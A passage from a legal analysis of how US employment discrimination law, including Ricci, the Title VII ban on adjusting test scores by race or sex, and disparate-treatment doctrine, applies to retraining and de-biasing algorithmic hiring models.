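The closest appellate case to retraining a model is the Second Circuit's *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013). Mark Maraschiello, a white police captain, came first in a 2006 exam for promotion to inspector, but there was no vacancy for most of the time his result was valid. Meanwhile, the city had asked a psychologist, Nancy Abrams, to review its police exams, partly because of civil rights lawsuits. She found that the job analysis was almost thirty years out of date and that multiple-choice questions were a poor way to test skills such as taking command. The city then hired a contractor to write a new exam.

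Candidates sat the written part of the new exam in February 2008. An inspector retired on 18 March, the oral part followed on 31 March, and the new list replaced the old one on 16 April. Maraschiello chose not to take the new exam. The inspector's job went to another white man, who had come second in the 2006 exam and first in the 2008 exam.

Maraschiello argued that the city had delayed the appointment so it could use a test it had adopted for racial reasons. The court acknowledged some evidence that the city wanted more racially balanced results, but ruled against him. The city's problem was "with the test itself, rather than with a particular set of results", and it had spent more than a year on the replacement. The judges cited Kennedy's design-stage passage as permitting this kind of work. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2013.

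This is good authority for replacing a flawed selection tool, even though people who did well under the old one lose their advantage. But the city was in a strong position. An expert had criticized the old exam, the city had given the written part of the new one before the vacancy arose, and Maraschiello could have taken it. Everyone on both lists was white, so the change did not move this promotion from one racial group to another. An employer that retrains its model within days of seeing results it dislikes, because it dislikes them, has a much weaker case.

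One part of the judges' reasoning is also weaker since *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024). They added that updating an exam did not create a "materially significant disadvantage" at work. In *Muldrow*, the Supreme Court held that an employee who challenges a transfer under Title VII must show some harm, but not significant harm. A future claimant could use that decision to argue that a reduced chance of selection is enough harm. The claimant would still have to show that the employer caused the harm because of race, and the distinction between redesigning a test and discarding its results remains useful for deciding that question.

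### Can an employer correct a model after using it?

Joshua Kroll and six co-authors applied *Ricci* to software in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). They argued that once an algorithm was in use, an organisation might not be able to revise it to correct discrimination. They concluded that designers should build fairness in from the start rather than rely only on audits of a running system. A year earlier, Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, one of Kroll's co-authors, had similarly argued that once an employer starts hiring with a model, it needs a strong basis in evidence to correct the model.

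In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, the law professor Pauline Kim (2017) replied that this misreads the case. She imagines a call centre that receives thousands of applications a month and uses an algorithm to pick the top 10% for review. After several months, the employer learns that the algorithm disproportionately screens out minority applicants, finds that some inputs are biasing the results without justification, and changes the process.

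Kim argues that the employer needs a strong basis in evidence only if it has first committed disparate treatment, which it has not done here. Future applicants have no right to the old algorithm and cannot claim to have relied on it, since they never knew how it worked. New Haven had to follow civil service rules and a union contract, whereas a private employer can normally change its hiring criteria at any time, provided it does not discriminate. Kim adds that all nine justices in *Ricci* accepted that an employer may think about race without committing disparate treatment.

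She also has a practical reason for resisting Kroll's conclusion. Bias often comes from outside the code, for instance from supervisors' unfair ratings, and careful design cannot always keep it out. Sometimes an employer can find the problem only by looking at the results. If the law let the employer audit those results but not correct the bias it found, the audit would mainly produce evidence for people suing the employer.

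Besides *Maraschiello*, Kim relies on *Carroll v. City of Mount Vernon*, in which a white firefighter's place on a promotion list expired while the city's lawyers reviewed minority firefighters' complaints. The trial court found no discriminatory intent and said that employers should be free to evaluate themselves. The Second Circuit affirmed in 2011.

Kim's argument about future applicants is stronger. Kroll and his co-authors shift between correcting an algorithm's results and revising the process that produces them, but *Ricci* restricts the first much more clearly than the second. Their reading would also have the odd result that an employer that discovered a fault in its model would have to keep using it on new applicants until it had gathered strong evidence of its own liability, while a competitor could build a fairer model from scratch without such evidence.

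Kim's argument is weaker where it depends on reliance. Applicants who did not rely on a model can still object to an employer that judges them by race, as Kennedy recognises in his second reason. Kim also considers the objection that a new model reduces some people's odds of selection. She answers that the objection assumes the old odds were fair, and that nobody is entitled to an unfair advantage. Her answer works well when the employer removes a useless feature, but less well when the feature predicted good performance and the employer removed it only to narrow the gap.

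In a later article, *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Kim adds that there is no single correct model for a fairer one to depart from, because developers make many choices and several models can perform equally well while selecting different people. An applicant therefore cannot easily claim a settled right to the outcome of any one model. This argument is convincing before the employer has used a model to score anybody, but less so afterwards, when there is a definite list of people who passed.

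### Hard cases

**Retraining between hiring rounds.** Suppose the example employer finishes its first round, lets the 210 successful applicants continue, and uses a retrained model for the next round. This is very close to Kim's call centre, and *Maraschiello* supports using the retrained model. The difficulty is with people who still hold a result from the old round, such as applicants the employer promised to consider for a year.

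A lawsuit against the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) shows how redesigning a selection tool can go wrong. Andrew Brigida, a white graduate of a college programme for air traffic controllers, scored 100% on the agency's aptitude test in April 2013, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. He says that in January 2014 the FAA told him to apply again under a new process, which began with a biographical questionnaire. He failed the questionnaire and sued in December 2015, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Brigida v. United States Department of Transportation*. The plaintiffs allege that fewer than 14% of about 4,000 graduates of such programmes passed the questionnaire, and that the FAA had not validated it. In May 2021 a federal judge ruled that the government had to face the suit, Law360 reported.

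That ruling did not establish that the FAA had discriminated. But Brigida had a test result and a relevant degree, which gives him a much stronger reliance argument than an applicant to Kim's call centre would have. An employer can reduce the risk by honouring old passes until a date it announces in advance.

**Re-scoring people already scored.** Kroll's warning is justified here. If the employer applies measure 1 to the same 600 applicants, at least four people in group A who had passed will now fail because the employer disliked the results by group. The fact that nobody has told them their scores may not protect the employer. New Haven's candidates won even though they did not know whether they had passed when the city began to consider discarding the results.

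The employer could instead let through everyone who passes under either model, which would mean at least 160 people from group A and at least 66 from group B, so nobody would lose a pass. But if interviews are scarce, the 210 people who originally passed would face more competition, which is similar to what the incumbents in *Brennan* complained about. The employer would be safer with strong evidence that the old model was unjustified, but the ban on score adjustment could still be an obstacle.

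A model that updates continuously has no single test date, so whether a change comes before or after the test has to be decided separately for each applicant. If an update affects only future applicants, it is a small redesign, and Kim's argument covers it. Re-scoring open applications after every update is different, because an applicant can be above the cutoff on Monday and below it on Tuesday. Even without re-scoring, an update can be a problem when people who applied in different weeks compete for one job, since the employer is changing the test partway through the competition.

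The trigger for an update also matters. An employer that fixes its training method in advance and lets the model learn from new data is following its own rules. If it instead programs the system to retrain whenever the ratio for current applicants drops below 0.8, it is reacting to a particular set of racial results, and automating the reaction does not obviously change that. A cautious employer would use one version of the model for each vacancy and save any corrections for the next one. None of the Second Circuit cases involved software, so this is an inference from cases about exams and seniority.

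### Timing and measures 1 and 2

Measure 1, which drops a useless feature, is legally well supported if the employer retrains the tool before scoring anyone, because no one has a result to lose. Group figures prompted the search for the feature, which raises a separate question about motive, but in *Maraschiello* a partly racial motive did not make a general overhaul unlawful.

The employer should find the feature using past or separate test data. If it scores the 600 applicants, sees the gap and then retrains the model, it is close to New Haven's position, even if it calls the scoring a trial.

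Once the 160 people in group A have passed, the employer needs the *Ricci* defence to justify measure 1. Under *Brennan*'s guidance, it would not have to prove that it would lose a disparate-impact case, but it would need to have its evidence against the old model before it changed any results.

Measure 2, the penalty on disparity during training, benefits from early timing in the same way. Nobody loses an existing result if the employer chooses the strength of the penalty, λ, on older data and then leaves it unchanged. But early timing only removes the objection that the employer took something away after the fact. Training with group labels could still be disparate treatment in itself.

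Measure 2 is also harder to defend once people have results. Removing a useless feature, as in measure 1, corrects a fault in the old model, but the penalty in measure 2 may reduce the gap by making predictions less accurate. If accuracy falls noticeably, the new model is not an equally valid alternative, and its better ratio is poor evidence that the old model was unlawful. If accuracy barely changes, the employer can argue that it has found a less discriminatory alternative, which puts it much closer to the position of an employer using measure 1.

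## The US ban on adjusting test scores by race or sex

Employers can avoid the main objection under *Ricci* by changing a model before anyone applies, but Section 703(l) of Title VII, added in 1991, separately bans adjusting test scores by race or sex. The ban has no exception for business necessity. If it covers hiring models, employers cannot lawfully use some of the best-known fairness interventions, no matter how early they adopt them.

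### Three prohibited acts

The ban, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 42* (2011), makes three acts unlawful when an employer does them "on the basis of race, color, religion, sex, or national origin":

1. adjusting the scores of "employment related tests"
2. using different cutoff scores for those tests
3. otherwise altering their results.

The ban covers only employment, and it applies to employers as well as to employment agencies and unions that refer people for work. A bank that sets separate credit-score cutoffs for men and women is subject to other discrimination laws instead.

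In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), the law professor Jason Bent traces the ban to a dispute over the General Aptitude Test Battery. By the late 1980s this set of twelve subtests was the most widely used employment test in the country, and state employment offices used it to decide whom to refer to employers. Ranking people by raw score would have produced large racial gaps and probably disparate impact claims, so the Department of Labor converted each score into a percentile within the candidate's own racial group. This practice is known as within-group scoring or *race-norming*.

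A raw score of 300 could put a white candidate at the 45th percentile and a black candidate at the 83rd, and the employer saw only the percentile. An office that referred everyone at or above the 80th percentile would refer the black candidate but not the white candidate with the same raw score.

In 1990 President George H. W. Bush vetoed a civil rights bill that he thought would lead to hiring quotas, and race-norming became one of the main issues in the negotiations over its replacement. An early Senate bill would have banned adjusting "ability tests", and a House bill covered only a "written employment test". The compromise that became law covers "employment related tests" but does not define the term.

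### How courts have read it

One of the clearest applications of the ban concerns firefighter hiring in Shreveport, Louisiana. The case, *Dean v. City of Shreveport* (DeMoss, 2006), was decided by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas. Applicants needed a score of 75 to pass a civil service exam. The city put white men, black men and women on three separate lists and advanced the top scorers from each, about twice as many people as it had vacancies. Half of the men who advanced were white and half were black, and nearly every woman who passed advanced.

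The court held that the separate lists amounted to different cutoff scores. According to Bent, it did not matter whether the process was otherwise a valid affirmative action plan.

The Wisconsin Attorney General read the ban more loosely in a formal legal opinion, *OAG 18-92* (1992). A state programme let agencies interview up to three extra people of a specified race or sex who had passed the exam but ranked below the usual top scorers. The opinion concluded that the ban allowed this because nobody's score changed and "cutoff" meant the minimum passing score, which was the same for everyone. On that view, Shreveport had only one cutoff, 75. The Fifth Circuit evidently treated the lowest successful score on each list as a cutoff, and its decision carries more weight than a state attorney general's opinion. Wisconsin also only added people to the interviews, whereas Shreveport's lists decided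 who got the limited places.

The ban applies even if an employer shows that its adjustment makes scores more accurate. In *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. City of Chicago* (2001), Judge Richard Posner gave the example of an employer that adds 10 points to every black candidate's score because it believes black candidates do better at work than on tests. He wrote that this would be forbidden race-norming, as would raising a black average of 100 to match a white average of 110.

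Courts have been more lenient about physical tests. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), the Fourth Circuit accepted that the FBI could require 30 push-ups from male trainees and 14 from female trainees if the two standards were equally burdensome. Because the court relied on physiological differences between the sexes, its reasoning would not help an employer adjust test scores by race, or adjust a model's scores for career histories by sex.

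### How the Supreme Court used the ban in Ricci

Justice Kennedy relied on the ban twice. He first argued that a ban on rescoring a test by race also counts against the "greater step" of discarding it. The comparison is debatable because discarding a test, unlike rescoring it by race, does not pick new winners.

Oddly, an employer may discard a test's results if it has a strong basis in evidence that the test is unlawful, but Kennedy mentioned no similar exception for adjusting them.

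The firefighters had also asked the Court to decide whether refusing to certify the results itself broke the ban, according to a brief posted by the Lawyers' Committee (2015), a civil rights organisation. The Court ruled for them on disparate treatment and did not answer that question.

Kennedy relied on the ban again when the U.S. Supreme Court rejected two of New Haven's alternatives, reweighting the exams and rounding the scores. New Haven would have rounded everyone's score in the same way. This matters for algorithms because even a formula that ignores race can apparently break the ban if the employer adopts it after the test for a racial reason.

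The early Senate bill would have stopped claimants from proposing score adjustments as a less discriminatory alternative. Congress left that clause out of the final ban, but *Ricci* has much the same effect.

### Does the ban cover a hiring model?

Bent argues that the model is not an "employment related test". Congress used the broader phrase "employment practice" in the disparate impact rule it also passed in 1991, so it presumably meant something narrower by "employment related test". The Americans with Disabilities Act, another federal discrimination law, lists tests separately from qualification standards and "other selection criteria". The 1991 debates were about aptitude tests, and nobody discussed software that learns from data.

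Bent also imagines an employer with a valid affirmative action plan that requires a 3.0 grade average from white applicants and 2.75 from minority applicants. He thinks the ban would not apply, because a grade average predicts success but is not an employment test, and he puts machine learning predictions in the same category.

The wording supports him to some extent, but the drafting history supports him less than he suggests. Congress dropped the word "written" from the House version, and Kennedy was willing to apply the ban to a combination of written and oral exams. The Wisconsin Attorney General, who otherwise read the ban narrowly, defined a test as a measuring device and included job interviews that measure candidates' relative qualifications. A model that scores each applicant's file looks like a measuring device in that sense.

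The fact that Congress was not thinking about machine learning is also weak support for exempting models from the ban. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court applied Title VII to sexual orientation and gender identity, although few people in 1964 would have expected it to. An employer defending its model against a disparate impact claim will want to prove that the model measures fitness for the job, which makes it awkward to argue that the model is not a test.

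Personnel psychologists read the ban more broadly. *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go* (Hickman, Huynh and colleagues, 2024), a review of ways to reduce bias in hiring models, assumes that the ban covers these models.

The answer may depend on what the model scores. If it marks a coding exercise or a recorded interview, there seems to be little reason to exempt software when a human marker would not be exempt. Bent's argument is strongest for a model that ranks people by their career histories, as the example employer's model may do. No appellate court seems to have settled the question, so an employer that relies on his reading takes a considerable risk.

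If the model is a test, its score is almost certainly a "result". An employer might reply that it never *altered* the score, because it built the group difference into the model from the start and there was no earlier score to change.

One of Bent's examples suggests that this reply would fail. He imagines a city where a written exam predicts performance well for white candidates and a field test predicts it well for nonwhite candidates. The city weights the written exam at 75% for white candidates and 25% for nonwhite candidates. Bent accepts that the ban forbids this weighting, even though the candidates never have a common score. If a hiring model counts as a test, the same reasoning would rule out training a separate model for each group.

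Whether a change in a model's training alters results "on the basis of" race or sex depends on how that phrase is read. It could mean that an applicant's own race or sex affects their score, or that the employer changed everyone's scores because of the pattern across groups. *Ricci*'s remarks on rounding support the second reading, at least once results exist.

Before *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), Nassau County, New York, had agreed with the Justice Department to develop a police entrance exam with less adverse impact. The county gave candidates an exam with 25 parts but counted only nine, a combination that predicted job performance and reduced the disadvantage to minority candidates. The Second Circuit held that this was not race-norming. The county had considered race when it designed the exam, but it scored every candidate the same way.

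Nassau County chose the nine parts after people had taken the exam, which resembles the rounding that Kennedy condemned. The best distinction is that the county was still deciding how to score the exam, whereas New Haven had already fixed its method and produced results. *Hayden* also predates *Ricci*, and a court today might not let an employer redesign an exam as much after people have taken it.

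### The five measures under the ban

If the example model is a test, measure 3 explicitly violates the ban because the cutoff is 70 for group A and 65 for group B. Adding five points to every score in group B would have the same effect and would be just as unlawful. Posner's example shows that this would be true even if there were evidence that people in group B who score 65 do the job as well as people in group A who score 70.

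Measure 4 is in effect within-group scoring, because taking the top 35% of each group means taking everyone at or above the 65th percentile of their own group. Shreveport also had one official pass mark and ranked people on separate lists, which weakens the defense that the employer set no second cutoff and changed no score. The Wisconsin opinion gives the employer little support, since measure 4 fails twenty people in group A who would otherwise have passed.

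Measure 1 does not alter any results if the employer retrains the model before scoring anyone. If the employer has already scored the 600 applicants and re-scores them with the retrained model, it would have to argue that it would have corrected the error whoever benefited, much as New Haven's exam company dropped a faulty question and gave everyone credit for it. That argument is harder to make if the employer looked for the error only because group B had done badly. Strong evidence that the old model was unlawful might justify discarding its results but not re-scoring the same people.

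Measure 2 also alters no existing results if the employer trains the model in advance. A challenger could argue that group labels shaped every score, but *Hayden* and Justice Kennedy's approval of fair test design both weigh against that argument. Using the penalty to re-score current applicants would be harder to defend under this ban, as it is under *Ricci*.

Measure 5, a preference between tied applicants, leaves both scores at 81 and both cutoffs at 70. According to the Wisconsin Attorney General, the sponsors of the 1991 law said they were not trying to control how employers use accurately reported scores. The preference therefore probably falls outside the ban, although it must still satisfy the ordinary rule against disparate treatment. If the employer rounds scores to create more ties for group B to win, the rounding is open to challenge under *Ricci*.

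### Banding

*Banding* treats scores as equal when the difference between them is too small to mean much. New Haven's version was simple rounding, but psychologists often calculate the width of a band from a test's measurement error. If s is the standard deviation of the scores and r is the test's reliability (1 for a test with no random error), the standard error of one score is

s√(1 − r)

The standard error of the difference between two people's scores is √2 times the standard error of one score, and the band is often set at 1.96 times the standard error of the difference. If the scores have a standard deviation (s) of 10 and a reliability (r) of 0.91, one score has a standard error of 3, and the band is about 8.3 points wide. If the best candidate scored 92, everyone who scored at least 84 would count as tied.

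In *Chicago Firefighters*, white firefighters challenged promotions in Chicago's fire department, and one of them argued that banding exam scores was race-norming. Earlier courts had approved banding as a form of affirmative action, but none had considered whether the ban allowed it. Posner held that banding is not race-norming in itself. He reasoned that schools band scores when they replace number grades with letters, and that it may be misleading to give different grades to people who answered 199 and 200 questions correctly. He added that banding would be unlawful if an employer adopted it to make black candidates' lower scores seem higher, a remark Kennedy later quoted in *Ricci*.

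Posner's defence of banding works best when the employer breaks ties without considering race, but banding then does little to close the gap between groups. Hickman and colleagues conclude that banding reliably reduces adverse impact only when the employer uses group membership to choose within a band.

The formula is also difficult to apply to a hiring model because the model will normally give the same file the same score every time, so repeating the test reveals no error. The employer would have to estimate uncertainty another way, for instance by retraining the model on different samples of past employees and measuring how much each applicant's score changes.

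### Ranking only the pairs that can be ranked

A fixed band still has arbitrary edges. In the example above, 84 counts as equal to 92, but 83 does not. Salem, Desai and Gupta (2022), in *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back*, propose a more flexible method that uses a *partial order*, a ranking that can leave some pairs of candidates unranked. Each candidate gets a range of plausible scores, and one candidate ranks above another only if their ranges do not overlap.

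Suppose three people score 82, 68 and 67, the scores are accurate to within 3 points, and the employer can interview two of them. An ordinary ranking always selects the first two. Under the partial order, the first person outranks the others, but the other two have overlapping ranges, 65–71 and 64–70, so the employer can choose between them at random for the second interview.

The ranges can also differ in width. In another of their examples, the training data includes few nonbinary people, so the model is less sure about Max, a nonbinary candidate. Max's range is 80–90, Adam's is 85–87 and Trisha's is 92–95. Trisha outranks both, but the employer cannot rank Max against Adam.

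Salem and colleagues argue that courts already accept the idea behind their method, which uses partial orders. In 1983 the Second Circuit approved a procedure that grouped candidates into zones based on measurement error. They distinguish partial orders from within-group scoring, which makes the groups' score distributions similar and then ranks everyone. A partial order imposes no quota and sometimes produces a less balanced selection than the raw scores would.

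This defence is fairly strong when everyone's range has the same width, or when the width depends on how much data the model has on similar files. It is much weaker when the employer sets the width by race or sex. Two people with the same file and score could then get different ranges, and so different chances of an interview, because of their race or sex, which is hard to distinguish from altering a result.

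One version of the method also adjusts predicted scores separately for each group before building the ranges. If the model counts as a test, that step appears to be what the ban forbids. Salem and colleagues also suggest grouping candidates by statistical clustering without using protected attributes, which would be easier to defend.

### Which methods respect the ban, and how well they work

Hickman and colleagues reviewed 328 articles on fairness and bias mitigation from computer science and organisational research. In their view, an employer may use group data to develop and check a model, but a method that needs to know each applicant's group in order to score them is probably unlawful. They acknowledge that no court has tested whether employers may use group data for development and checking. In the table, validity means how well scores predict an outcome such as job performance.

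| Method | Needs the applicant's group at scoring | Reported effect | Likely to respect the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample training data to even out group differences | No | Smaller gap, little loss of accuracy | Yes |
| Remove inputs with large group differences | No | Smaller gap, but validity usually falls | Yes |
| Train for validity and a small gap together | No | Can keep validity while shrinking the gap | Yes |
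| Transform inputs differently for each group | Yes | Can reduce bias without much loss of validity | No |
| Train a separate model for each group | Yes | Can raise validity and shrink the gap | No |
| Change decisions or cutoffs by group afterwards | Yes | Shrinks the gap, but tends to cost the most validity | No |

Measures 3 and 4 belong in the last row, so in their case the ban mostly deprives employers of a relatively poor tool. Losing separate models matters more, because they can help when the same information predicts performance differently in different groups. Measure 2 belongs in the third row, and the evidence for it is encouraging. Measure 1 should work better than removing inputs usually does, because the feature it drops adds nothing to prediction.

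Even a lawful method can make predictions less fair in another sense. Let d<sub>Y</sub> be the gap between two groups in actual job performance and d<sub>X</sub> the gap in their scores, both in standard deviations, and let r be the correlation between scores and performance in the higher-scoring group. Hickman and colleagues give an approximate measure of predictive bias:

d<sub>Y</sub> − r·d<sub>X</sub>

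Suppose two groups differ by 0.4 standard deviations in average performance and 0.8 in average test score, and the correlation between scores and performance is 0.5. The model then predicts a performance gap of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which matches the actual gap, so its predictions are correct on average for both groups. If the employer halves the score gap and nothing else changes, the predicted gap falls to 0.2, and the model overestimates the lower-scoring group's performance by 0.2 standard deviations. This assumes the performance figures are accurate. If biased managers produced them, the original model may have been the inaccurate one.

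Hickman and colleagues suspect that most organisations will accept some predictive bias to reduce adverse impact, because no statute directly addresses predictive bias. An employer that later wants to correct the bias will have to retrain the model for everyone, since the ban prohibits the simpler fix of adjusting one group's scores.

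## When using a protected attribute in a model is disparate treatment

The score-adjustment ban covers only employment tests, so some hiring models may fall outside it. Title VII's general ban on disparate treatment is not limited to tests, so the employer's legal risk depends on how it used the protected attribute.

### Four uses of group data

"Using race in a model" can refer to four different things an employer does with group data. The employer can measure a model's results by group, use group labels to choose or train a model, use the attribute as an input to each prediction, or apply a different rule to the output for each group.

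Two questions help separate these uses. Would an applicant's result change if only her recorded group changed? Could her result have been different if the designers had ignored group data?

| Use | In the hiring example | Does changing only the recorded group change the result? | Could ignoring group data in the design have changed the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring results by group | Finding the 0.625 ratio | No | No |
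| Choosing or training a model with group labels | Measures 1 and 2 | No | Yes |
| Feeding the attribute into each prediction | None of the five | Often | Yes |
| Applying a group-specific rule to the output | Measures 3, 4 and 5 | Yes, near a cutoff or in a tie | Yes |

The first question follows Justice Neil Gorsuch's advice in *Bostock* for finding a cause: "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Kim thinks this advice suits human decision-makers but not models, which make no choices of their own. She would ask the second question, about what the designers chose. The difference matters most for measure 2, the penalty on disparity during training, which could count as disparate treatment only under the second question.

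Measuring a model's outcomes by group is the safest use of a protected attribute. Title VII forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify" applicants in a way that deprives them of opportunities, and counting how many people in each group pass deprives nobody of an opportunity. Harned and Wallach (2020) point out in *Stretching Human Laws to Apply to Machines* that federal rules have long required employers with 100 or more staff to report their workforce's demographics. When plaintiffs challenged the race questions in the US census, a federal court distinguished collecting such data from using it to classify people.

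Xiang (2021) writes in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* that many companies still avoid collecting data on protected attributes because they fear it will expose them to discrimination claims. In 2019 the federal housing department proposed a rule that would have given them another reason, by shielding housing algorithms from disparate impact claims if they used no protected attributes or close proxies. The department dropped the idea from the final rule as premature.

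Group-specific rules are at the other extreme. Even Kim, who defends more uses of race than most, thinks selecting a fixed percentage of top scorers from each racial group (measure 4) is probably unlawful. *Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) compares separate cutoffs to the University of Michigan admissions system that the Supreme Court struck down in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), which gave minority applicants 20 extra points on a 150-point scale. In *Parents Involved* (2007), the Court also rejected Seattle's use of race as a tiebreaker for places at oversubscribed schools, a practice close to measure 5. Both cases applied the Constitution to public bodies. But a private employer that uses measure 3, 4 or 5 also decides some results by group, so it needs a justification under Title VII.

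Most of the disagreement is about the two uses in between.

### Race-conscious design as non-discrimination

Kim argues that much de-biasing is not discrimination, so an employer should not have to defend it as affirmative action. In Kim's view, starting with affirmative action, as Bent does and as Ho and Xiang do, means conceding that the employer has treated someone worse because of race. The employer must then meet a heavy burden to justify that treatment.

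Her first premise is that the law restricts what employers do to individuals because of race, but does not restrict every decision they make with race in mind. In *Duffy v. Wolle*, an employer advertised a post nationally to attract a diverse pool, and a man who wanted the job lost it to a woman. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found no discrimination. The wider search had reduced the man's chances, but there was no evidence that the employer chose the woman because of her sex.

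Her second premise is that many interventions only remove a fault. A designer who drops supervisors' biased ratings from the training data has thought about race, but has not deprived white applicants of anything they were entitled to. Changing what a model predicts can also remove a fault. One American health care algorithm used past spending to estimate which patients needed extra help. Black patients had cost less than equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. When researchers made it predict chronic conditions instead, it was about as accurate and the racial gap shrank substantially.

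Her third premise, that no single correct model exists, also makes causation harder to prove. Researchers have found that one person's result can change when someone else is removed from the training data or when a different random sample is drawn. A rejected applicant therefore cannot easily show that she would have passed if the designers had ignored race.

However, the employer often has a comparison model on its own computers. In measure 2, setting the penalty λ to zero gives the ordinary model, built from the same data by the same procedure. At least eight people in group A pass under that model and fail under the penalised one. Random variation makes any single comparison unreliable, but an expert witness could train each version a hundred times on different samples. If an applicant passed in 95 runs without the penalty and in 10 with it, chance would be a poor explanation for her rejection.

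Kim anticipates part of this and replies that nobody can calculate a person's odds across every plausible model, and that lower odds alone are not disparate treatment, as *Duffy* shows. She adds that a race-aware method may help some white applicants and hurt others. These replies are weaker for measure 2 than for measure 1, because the penalty exists to shrink the gap between groups and provides no other reason for a rejection. Kim accepts that the law on such automated methods is uncertain. In her view, a model is more vulnerable the more its designers appear to seek proportional results for their own sake, and more defensible the more they can give a substantive reason for each change.

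### Feeding the attribute into predictions

Kim also defends some models that take race as an input. Ho and Xiang give an example of why a designer might want one. Suppose minority students take fewer elective computer science courses because they feel alienated in them. The number of electives then predicts job performance well for the majority but hardly at all for the minority. A model without group data gives everyone the same credit per course, so it undervalues strong minority candidates. If the model has group data, it can give the courses little weight for minority candidates, which makes its predictions more accurate and may also reduce the gap between the groups.

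Such a model does not aim at any fixed proportion, and it does not help every minority candidate. A minority candidate who took many electives, for example, gets less credit for them than before. Kim therefore sees no systematic preference for one race and thinks courts should treat the model as lawful.

The case law on averages is a serious obstacle. The Supreme Court rejected a pension plan that charged women more because women, on average, lived longer. It held that "[e]ven a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" for treating an individual differently. The minority candidate with many electives could likewise complain that the model discounts her courses because of how other members of her group performed. Kim's proposal to ask about the designers' choices doesn't help much here, because the designers chose to make the result depend on race. If the model also counts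 as an employment test, the score-adjustment ban is a further problem.

### Ho and Xiang's prediction

Ho and Xiang expect courts to treat most fairness methods as racial classifications. They write mainly about government bodies and the Constitution, although they think much of Title VII law is similar.

The Supreme Court has moved towards *anticlassification*, the principle that the law should not sort people by race or sex, even for a good purpose. The Court was especially hostile to formulas. It struck down the University of Michigan's points system in *Gratz*, but on the same day it upheld the university's law school programme in *Grutter v. Bollinger*, because the law school considered race flexibly as part of each applicant's whole file. A model has to express any preference as a number, so it looks much more like the points system.

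Ho and Xiang reject the defence that race is only one of a model's many inputs, because the university in *Gratz* also considered grades, test scores, essays and several other factors. They think that using race only in training looks better legally, but that it can have the same effect as using race directly and often makes the model less accurate. A court that applied strict scrutiny might therefore find the method poorly tailored to its purpose.

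Kim objects to extending a conclusion drawn from a few examples, such as separate cutoffs for Black and white borrowers, to every race-aware method. The affirmative action cases all concerned governments that applied racial categories to individuals. Dropping an unreliable feature or collecting better data on a minority group does not do that.

Ho and Xiang could reply that they are predicting how judges will react, and that judges have since become less tolerant. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, which had considered race as one factor in reviewing each applicant's whole file. The ruling makes their prediction convincing for models that take race as an input and for group-specific rules, but less so for a model that scores everyone by the same formula, because none of these cases involved one. Ho and Xiang look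 for a defence in government contracting law, which allows some race-based remedies for an institution's own past discrimination.

### Labels in training, none at the decision

Harned and Wallach defend a compromise in which the developer uses race to train the model but withholds it when the model scores applicants. They compare this with two alternatives.

The first alternative is to withhold race throughout. In 2012, Xerox used a recruitment system that had no data on race. The distance between home and work was one of the best predictors of how long someone would stay, but where people live often correlates with race, so the company had that feature withheld too. Even then, another feature will usually be a proxy for race. The second alternative is to use race when scoring people, which Harned and Wallach think Title VII forbids.

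They defend the compromise with two main arguments. First, every applicant faces the same model, so the employer applies the same policy to every race. Second, employers may already collect data on race to audit their hiring and make it fairer for later applicants, and training a model with race labels serves the same purpose at an earlier stage.

They also think a rejected applicant would struggle to prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. She could not show that the employer departed from its policy or invented its reason afterwards, because the employer had finalized the model before she applied.

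Harned and Wallach acknowledge that an employer that infers race from postcodes and rejects people on that basis is discriminating in two steps instead of one, even if it applies the rule to everybody. Kim gives a similar example, in which a designer uses racial data to find proxies for a group he dislikes and trains a model to exclude that group. The lack of a race column in the finished model would not excuse him.

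One argument is that an employer with a reasonable definition of fairness has a credible reason for using its model, so a claim of pretext fails. But a rejected applicant will argue that reducing a racial gap for its own sake is not a legitimate reason, and calling the employer's definition of fairness reasonable does not settle that.

The audit analogy is also incomplete, because a training penalty changes the scores and an audit doesn't. A closer comparison is an employer that audits one model and then designs a better one. *Ricci* gives some support for doing this, and measure 2 combines the two steps in one calculation. Xiang is still sceptical. She sees no consistent reason for courts to ignore race in the training data if they treat its presence in a model as suspicious.

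The best argument for the compromise is that Title VII protects individuals, and under measure 2, two people with identical files get the same score whatever their race. The strength of this argument depends on what the model learns to score highly.

### Hair length as a stand-in for sex

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) tested the question in their title, *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, with invented hiring data on 2,000 people. In the data, employers hired on experience alone, and a candidate with about ten years had a 50% chance of being hired. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, so employers hired far more men. The data also included hair length, which was greater on average for women but played no part in hiring.

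The researchers then trained a model to equalise hiring rates without using sex to score anyone. It hired women at 105% of the rate for men, but did so by rewarding long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience lost their places because their hair was short, and some less experienced men with long hair gained places.

No sensible employer would include hair length, but other traits that correlate with sex can serve the same purpose. A model reduces the penalty by shrinking the gap, and if it cannot use sex directly, it can do this only through such traits. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes a more realistic example, in which an admissions model favours applicants in human–computer interaction, a field that more women have chosen, over applicants in machine learning.

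Lipton and colleagues also used real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme. Men and women had nearly equal admission rates, so the researchers introduced a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. Applicants' sex was hard to predict from the other data. Training for parity still changed 43 people in the test data from admitted to rejected, including five women whose files looked typically male.

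If the other data reveals group membership completely, the problem is worse. Let x be an applicant's file, z her group, and f(x, z) a rule that treats the groups differently. If some calculation g recovers the group from the file, so that z = g(x), then

f(x, z) = f(x, g(x))

The right-hand side uses only the file, yet it gives every applicant the same result as the group-specific rule. Such a model could apply cutoffs of 70 and 65 without any data labelled "group". In practice, files are unlikely to reveal every applicant's group, but detailed ones can come close.

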